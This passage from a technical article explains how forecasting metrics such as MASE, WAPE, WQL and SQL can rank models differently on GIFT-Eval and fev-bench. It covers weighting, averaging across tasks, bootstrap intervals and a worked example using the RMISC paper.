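2. Divide it by the seasonal naive forecast's value on the same task.
3. Combine the ratios of all tasks with a geometric mean.

Shchur and colleagues count 97 tasks from 55 datasets in GIFT-Eval and 100 tasks from 96 datasets in fev-bench. GIFT-Eval reports the geometric mean, so lower is better. fev-bench reports a skill score, which is 1 minus the geometric mean, so higher is better and a relative error of 0.65 becomes a skill score of 35%. *Timestral* (2026), which introduces a family of forecasting models, lists both kinds of score in adjacent columns of a table, where a reader can easily mix up which direction is better.

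GIFT-Eval's probabilistic score is a weighted quantile loss (WQL), although it is called CRPS. *Timer-S1* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026), a report on a forecasting model, describes the WQL as a common approximation of the CRPS.

Dividing by the baseline's error removes differences of scale between datasets but not within them. Suppose a benchmark has two tasks. The first contains the small shop and the large one. The baseline, a seasonal naive forecast, misses by 2 units for the small shop and 500 for the large one, while a model misses by 2 and 250. The second task is a power grid, where the baseline misses by 10,000 megawatt-hours and the model by 9,000. Suppose also that each series' seasonal error equals the baseline's error on that series.

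| | Shops, model ÷ baseline | Grid, model ÷ baseline | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAPE | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| MASE | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| WAPE, small shop's error doubled | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| MASE, small shop's error doubled | 1.25 | 0.90 | 1.06 |

The grid's large numbers give it no extra influence. But doubling the model's error at the small shop barely changes the WAPE score, while the MASE score goes from clearly better than the baseline to worse.

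How much a benchmark pools errors within a task depends on the implementation. *TimeRSI* (2026), which describes a self-improving agent system for deploying forecasting models, explains that fev-bench's official code calculates WQL separately for each target variable and forecast window, then averages the results. Errors in rainfall and temperature are therefore never summed together if they are separate targets. About a third of fev-bench's tasks have only one series, so on those tasks WQL pools only the steps within a window. A large series can dominate WQL only within the remaining tasks.

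### Averaging over tasks

An arithmetic mean can make each of two models look 25% worse than the other, depending on which one is the baseline, as in the earlier example with ratios of 1/2 and 2. With a geometric mean, dividing one model's score by another's cancels the baseline's errors, so every baseline gives the same ranking. On fev-bench, the ranking can depend on the baseline only if a ratio falls outside the range from 0.01 to 100, because Shchur and colleagues clip ratios to that range.

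They also report a win rate, the share of a model's comparisons with other models, across all tasks, in which it has the lower error. A tie counts as half a win. The win rate always orders models the same way as the average rank. Because it ignores the size of each win, it can disagree with the skill score on the same metric. On fev-bench, TabPFN-TS has a higher SQL skill score than FlowState (41.5% against 39.9%) but a lower win rate (69.7% against 73.3%), so its wins must be larger or its losses smaller.

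Bosch, Shchur and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting*, found a similar conflict when they compared two ways of combining forecasts by MASE on 50 datasets. A linear combination had the better average rank (3.81 against 3.87), but a method that selects among several combinations had the lower geometric mean error (0.967 against 0.975). If one table ranks models by win rate and another by skill, they may disagree because they summarize the errors differently, even when both use the same metric.

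A model's average may include another model's scores. When developers report that their model trained on data from a fev-bench task, Shchur and colleagues replace its score on that task with the score of Chronos-Bolt, a successor to the original Chronos. They do this for Moirai-2.0 on 28% of the tasks. If a model fails on a task, they give it the seasonal naive forecast's score.

### Intervals from resampled tasks

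Two closely matched models might swap ranks if the benchmark used different tasks. Shchur and colleagues estimate this uncertainty with a bootstrap. For each pair of models, they draw 100 tasks at random, with replacement, from the benchmark's 100, so some tasks appear several times and others not at all. They recalculate the skill of one model relative to the other on this sample, repeat this 1,000 times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. They score both models on the same sample each time, so a draw with many hard tasks does not by itself favour either.

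Chronos-2 has a clear lead over every other model in the benchmark results. TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 are too close to separate. TiRex is slightly ahead on SQL skill (42.6% against 42.2%) and TimesFM-2.5 on MASE skill (30.2% against 30.0%). The SQL gap corresponds to a 0.7% difference in error. If the two models' errors typically differed by 10% in either direction on a single task, the average difference over 100 tasks would still be uncertain by about 2% either way, so the change in their order between the two metrics needs no explanation.

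The intervals probably understate the uncertainty, because they treat tasks as independent. Fifteen of the 100 tasks come from one collection of cloud-monitoring data, and four use the same Texas electricity data at different frequencies. As a check, Shchur and colleagues gave each domain, and then each group of frequencies, equal total weight. The order near the top hardly changed. Lower down, a neural network called TFT had a higher win rate than an ensemble of statistical methods when each task had equal weight (51.4% against 45.5%), but a lower one when each frequency group did (45.5% against 52.7%).

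Resampling tasks also does not measure the effect of luck in training. Measuring that requires training the same model several times, which takes a lot of compute. Bosch and colleagues used a single random seed because they had 44 models, 50 datasets and two kinds of forecast to evaluate.

### One name, several denominators

Papers calculate MASE differently. For fev-bench, Shchur and colleagues divide the forecast error by the seasonal error over the full history before the forecast. Vilhes and colleagues divide it by the average change from one step to the next, using only the context window the model receives, such as the last 128 or 512 values.

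The denominator can also change which model wins. Suppose hourly series A has a strong daily cycle, so it changes by 5 units from hour to hour but only by 3 from the same hour of the previous day. Hourly series B has no daily cycle and drifts, so it changes by 2 units from hour to hour and by 5 from the same hour of the previous day. Model 1 has mean absolute errors of 3 on A and 4 on B, while model 2 has 4.2 on A and 3 on B.

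| | MASE, day-to-day denominator | MASE, hour-to-hour denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| Model 2 | 1.00 | 1.17 |

Both versions of MASE are scale-invariant, but a different model scores better on each. Scaling by hour-to-hour changes gives more weight to series B, where model 2 is better. Dividing by the seasonal naive forecast's score would not help, since the denominators would still determine how much each series counts.

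MASE also depends on how much history is used to calculate the seasonal error. Suppose a company's sales differ from those of the same period a year earlier by 10 units for four years and by 40 in the fifth. The seasonal error averages 16 over the full history and 40 over the last year, so a forecast error of 40 gives a MASE of 2.5 with the full history and 1 with only the last year. Using only recent data therefore gives less weight to series that have become more volatile.

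Two people can get different numbers even from the same formula. Shchur and colleagues warn that a new version of pandas, a data library, can change the frequency that code infers for a series, which changes the assumed season length and therefore the MASE.

### Which models change places on GIFT-Eval

Liu and colleagues compare 14 methods on GIFT-Eval as of March 2026. The table shows the errors of the nine foundation models among them, relative to the seasonal naive forecast.

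| Model | MASE | Rank | CRPS (WQL) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer-S1 | 0.693 | 1 | 0.485 | 1–2 |
| Migas-1.0 | 0.697 | 2 | 0.598 | 9 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.698 | 3 | 0.485 | 1–2 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.705 | 4 | 0.490 | 4 |
| TiRex | 0.716 | 5 | 0.488 | 3 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 0.728 | 6 | 0.516 | 5 |
| Toto-1.0 | 0.750 | 7–8 | 0.517 | 6 |
| Sundial | 0.750 | 7–8 | 0.559 | 8 |
| TabPFN-TS | 0.771 | 9 | 0.544 | 7 |

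Nine of the 36 pairs change order between the two metrics, and seven of those involve Migas-1.0. The scores in the other two pairs are close. TimesFM-2.5 has a 1.5% lower MASE than TiRex but a 0.4% higher WQL, and Sundial has a 2.7% lower MASE than TabPFN-TS but a 2.8% higher WQL.

Migas-1.0's MASE is within 1% of Timer-S1's, but its WQL is 23% higher. Poor outer quantiles seem a more likely cause than weighting, though weighting could also produce such a gap. A model that gave its median at all nine quantile levels would have a WQL equal to its WAPE. For normally distributed outcomes, that is about 30% higher than the WQL of a model with the same median and perfect quantiles. At short, medium and long horizons alike, Migas-1.0 has the worst WQL of the nine models but one of the better MASEs. Its WAPE would show which explanation is right.

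Metrics can also differ in how large a lead they show. At long horizons, Timer-S1 has a relative MASE of 0.71 against 0.76 for Chronos-2, yet both have a WQL of 0.47. A reader who saw only the MASE results would conclude that Timer-S1 was clearly better for long forecasts.

### Matched comparisons on fev-bench

The two main metrics on fev-bench, MASE and SQL, weight series in the same way, so a disagreement between them must come from the quantiles. Shchur and colleagues chose SQL over WQL because it is scale-invariant. They also checked that none of their tasks has the near-zero seasonal errors that can make MASE and SQL unreliable.

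CatBoost, a method based on decision trees, has a higher MASE skill than TFT (23.7% against 20.5%) but a much lower SQL skill (23.0% against 32.2%). Its median forecasts are better on average, but its forecasts of the other quantiles are so much worse that TFT scores higher on SQL.

Comparing MASE with WAPE, and SQL with WQL, isolates the effect of the weighting. Shchur and colleagues publish a separate leaderboard for each of the four metrics. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists the average ranks of eight models on each metric as of February 2026 on its page *Probabilistic time series forecasting on AVG RANK FEV leaderboard*.

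| Model | MASE | WAPE | SQL | WQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiTS | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| Chronos-2 | 2.25 | 2.50 | 1.88 | 2.00 |
| TabPFN-TS | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.38 | 3.25 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 5.06 | 5.31 | 5.31 | 5.69 |
| Toto | 5.06 | 5.44 | 5.31 | 5.69 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 5.35 | 5.69 | 5.81 | 6.06 |
| TiRex | 6.00 | 4.75 | 6.00 | 5.69 |
| Sundial | 7.19 | 6.94 | 7.44 | 7.44 |

Three of the 28 pairs change order between MASE and WAPE, all because TiRex rises from seventh place to fourth. Its average rank improves by 1.25, while no other model's changes by more than 0.4. Between SQL and WQL, TiRex rises from seventh to a three-way tie for fourth, but its average rank improves by only 0.31 and just one pair changes order. No pair changes order when quantile errors replace point errors, either from MASE to SQL or from WAPE to WQL, so only the change in weighting reordered the models. TiRex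 apparently does relatively well on series with large errors.

These figures are weak evidence. Nearly all are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests an average over 16 tasks. They can't cover all of fev-bench, where TiRex had the second-highest win rate on both MASE and SQL. The ranks of eight models should also add up to 36 for each metric, but the totals range from 35.4 to 37.6, so small gaps may come from errors in ranking the models or copying the figures.

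The leading methods have changed since then. In September 2026, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the top entries among 29 methods on fev-bench were TimesFM-3, two variants of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto-2.0. A month later, *TimeRSI* reported first place on all four metrics, with a WAPE skill of 44.8% and a WQL skill of 55.8%. When one system leads under both weightings, a user looking for the best system doesn't have to choose between the weightings.

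The same name may refer to different versions of a model on different benchmarks, so this is worth checking. *Timestral* notes that the fev-bench entry for TiRex-2 uses a version made specifically for that benchmark. Comparing its SQL on fev-bench with its WQL on GIFT-Eval would therefore compare different versions as well as different metrics.

### A procedure for reading a disagreement

When two metrics favour different models, these checks find most causes, roughly in order of effort:

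1. Find out which errors went into one sum before the division, and which denominator the metric used.
2. Compare two metrics that differ in only one respect, such as MASE and WAPE.
3. Look at the errors for each series, or for groups of similar series.
4. Compare the difference with the variation between training runs and between samples of tasks.
5. Find out which loss each model minimised in training, and on which scale.

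The third check can be informative even when the metrics agree. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) splits benchmark results into eight groups of series. On GIFT-Eval's short horizons, TimesFM-3 has the lowest error in six groups and Toto-2.0 in the other two. On medium horizons, TimesFM-3 leads in most groups, but in one group Chronos-2's error is 14% lower than TimesFM-3's. A metric that gave that group more weight could easily put Chronos-2 first.

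### The procedure applied to one table

In *RMISC*, Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026) compiled 142 billion values of real multivariate data, in which several variables are recorded together. They trained versions of Chronos-2, GTT, Moirai-2.0 and TimesFM-2.5 on seven mixtures of data. They recommend adding their collection to the usual mixture of real single-variable series and synthetic multivariate ones, because this lowered MASE by an average of 4.5%. In their detailed results, WQL fell by only 1.7%, and the two metrics disagree on one part of the benchmarks.

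| Benchmark data | Average change in MASE | Models with lower MASE | Average change in WQL | Models with lower WQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fev-bench, single-variable | −6.2% | 4 of 4 | −3.2% | 4 of 4 |
| fev-bench, multivariate | −4.6% | 4 of 4 | −5.3% | 4 of 4 |
| GIFT-Eval, single-variable | −1.1% | 2 of 4 | −0.1% | 2 of 4 |
| GIFT-Eval, multivariate | −5.9% | 4 of 4 | +1.7% | 1 of 4 |

The metrics may disagree because the WQL on GIFT-Eval pools all variables of a multivariate dataset, which would let those with the largest values dominate. The official code for fev-bench scores each variable separately, and the metrics agree on that benchmark. Another possible cause is how MASE is averaged. The MASE values range from about 0.9 to 3, whereas good models score around 0.7 on GIFT-Eval relative to the seasonal naive forecast. The values are therefore probably plain averages of unscaled MASE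 scores, which give more weight to datasets with a high MASE.

The second check fails, because Sun and colleagues report only MASE and WQL, which differ in both weighting and quantiles.

For the third, the table has no results for single series, but it does allow a comparison between groups of data. The seven mixtures form 21 pairs for each model. Across the four models, MASE and WQL disagree about which mixture is better in 38 of 78 pairs for GIFT-Eval's multivariate data. This count leaves out pairs affected by a WQL of 3.000 that is apparently a misprint for 0.300. In the other three groups combined, the metrics disagree in only 34 of 252 pairs. Whatever the cause, the disagreement is concentrated in GIFT-Eval's multivariate data, where the two metrics rank the mixtures almost independently.

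The fourth check weakens the result because the table gives only one score for each combination of model and mixture, without intervals. Sun and colleagues also removed benchmark datasets that overlapped with their training data, which leaves fewer to average over. The changes in WQL on the multivariate GIFT-Eval data range from −2.3% to +5.2%. When Stepka and colleagues repeated runs on the monthly M1 series, the standard deviation of WQL between runs was 5% to 10% of its value. An average over many datasets should vary less, but three small increases out of four could still be chance.

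The training loss can't be the main explanation, because each model kept the same loss for all seven mixtures. The loss could still affect how a model responds to new data. In this paper, "SQL" stands for "sum quantile loss", Sun and colleagues' name for the training loss of Chronos-2, and not for the scaled quantile loss of fev-bench.

The fev-bench results therefore make a good case for adding the new data, since all four models improved on both metrics. For multivariate data like GIFT-Eval's, there is some reason to add it if the user wants lower errors relative to each series' usual changes, but none so far if the user cares about total error. Calculating WAPE from the existing forecasts, both pooled over variables and separately for each variable, would show how much of the conflict comes from the weighting.
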